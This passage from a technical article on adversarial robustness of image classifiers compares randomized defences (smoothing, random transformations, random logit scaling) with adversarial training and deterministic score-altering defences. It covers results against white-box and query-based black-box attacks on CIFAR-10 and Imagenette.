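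Smoothing provides a proof of robustness, but only within a small radius. On a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values has a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than five times the radius of 0.32. That radius covers every perturbation only if each value changes by at most about 1.5/255. To cover 8/255 with σ = 0.25, the network would have to make fewer than two errors per trillion noisy copies. With σ = 1, it would need to be right on only 96% of copies, but the standard deviation of the noise would equal the whole range of pixel values.

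This guarantee comes from averaging over a wide distribution of noise, which prevents the answer from changing quickly as the image changes. The attacker's uncertainty about the draw contributes nothing to it, because with enough draws the vote is effectively deterministic.

### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training is a practical standard for judging random defences. Sitawarin and colleagues compared their tuned random defence with two deterministic networks, one trained with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and the other with TRADES, a variant that penalises changes in the network's output near each training image. They tested the random defence against the strong attack with aggregated momentum. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on Imagenette.

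| Network | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | Imagenette, no attack | Imagenette, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.1% | 0.0% | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Random transformations | 81.1% | 29.9% | 89.0% | 6.3% |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 80.7% | 41.3% | 88.8% | 8.7% |
| Adversarial training | 81.9% | 45.3% | 78.3% | 37.1% |
| TRADES | 81.3% | 46.9% | 87.4% | 33.2% |

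On CIFAR-10, random transformations reduced accuracy on unattacked images as much as adversarial training did, but added much less robustness. On Imagenette, the random defence was only 1.6 points more accurate than TRADES on unattacked images, and almost 27 points less accurate under attack.

Combining the two methods did not beat adversarial training alone on either dataset, but the combination may have suffered from weak training examples. The noise slows the search for strong adversarial examples during training as well as during an attack. Sitawarin and colleagues used 50 attack steps during training, while their attack needs more than 1,000 to come close to its full strength on this defence. They acknowledge that training with 1,000 steps might in theory produce a robust random network on Imagenette, but it required too much computation to try.

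All the accuracies under attack are upper bounds, and the bounds for the random networks are probably looser because attacks on them converge slowly. Better attacks are therefore more likely to widen the gap than to close it.

### Attackers who can only send queries

The case for randomness is stronger against attackers who cannot see the network. In slides on the study of preprocessing defences, Gao says that random defences still make black-box attacks harder, even though most fail against standard white-box ones. A black-box attacker estimates the gradient from small differences in scores, which random changes between queries can hide. Averaging removes this noise too, but here each extra draw requires another query, and a service can limit queries or charge for them.

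*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) proposes a defence that randomises the output instead of the input. For each query, it multiplies all the logits by the same random factor before computing the probabilities, which changes the scores but not the label. Suppose the true class leads by 2 logits in a two-class problem, and an attacker's small change reduces the lead to 1.9. Without the scaling, the true class's probability would fall from 0.88 to 0.87. If the random factor is 0.5 for the first query and 2 for the next, the attacker instead sees it rise from 0.73 to 0.98 and rejects a useful change.

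Dashtbani and colleagues report that the method improved robustness against Square Attack by up to 80%. They also tested attackers who average over repeated queries, and say that random scaling outperformed other random defences and significantly increased the effort required of the attacker. This can help a service that limits queries, but it does not remove any adversarial examples.

An attacker who sees all the probabilities may not need to average over repeated queries. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits multiplied by the random factor. Dividing one such difference by another cancels the factor, just as scaling cancels in the DLR loss of Croce and Hein. With at least three classes and enough decimal places in the scores, the attacker can compute a ratio free of the defence's noise from a single query, although experiments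 would be needed to show how well an attack based on it works.

Random scaling also has no effect on attacks that use only the predicted label, as Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge. These attacks typically take thousands of queries, compared with dozens for the best score-based attacks, so the defence cannot force an attacker to use more queries than a label-only attack needs. Defences that randomise the input, by contrast, change some labels between queries. *PopSkipJump* (2021) presents a label-only attack designed for classifiers with random answers, and an attacker who can resubmit an image may also benefit from an occasional favourable draw.

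Dashtbani and colleagues compared random scaling with AAA, a deterministic defence that alters the scores so that the attacker's loss rises and falls like a sine wave. Attacks that always move to a lower loss get stuck in the troughs. Dashtbani and colleagues devised the Pendulum attack for this defence. It reverses direction after a set number of failed attempts, which lets it climb out of a trough, and it improved the success rate of existing attacks by more than 35%. They take this as evidence that random defences have an advantage over deterministic ones.

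Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in a later paper with one of the same authors, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. They object that attackers can average randomness away or send more queries. Their deterministic defence adjusts the scores so that the attacker's estimated gradient points away from the true one, while keeping the label and limiting the total change in the scores. They report better robustness than existing defences against score-based attacks, with no loss of accuracy, and say that the defence also works against adaptive attacks. However, attackers can sometimes exploit a predictable distortion. One version of AAA reversed the slope of the loss, so an attacker could defeat it by moving in the opposite direction.

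None of this success carries over to white-box attackers. Random scaling and gradient confusion never change the predicted label, so every adversarial example for the undefended network also fools the defended one, and the worst-case robust accuracy is the same with or without the defence. Attackers don't need the altered scores, because they can compute the gradient from the original logits if they have the weights, or compute adversarial images on a similar network and submit them if they don't.
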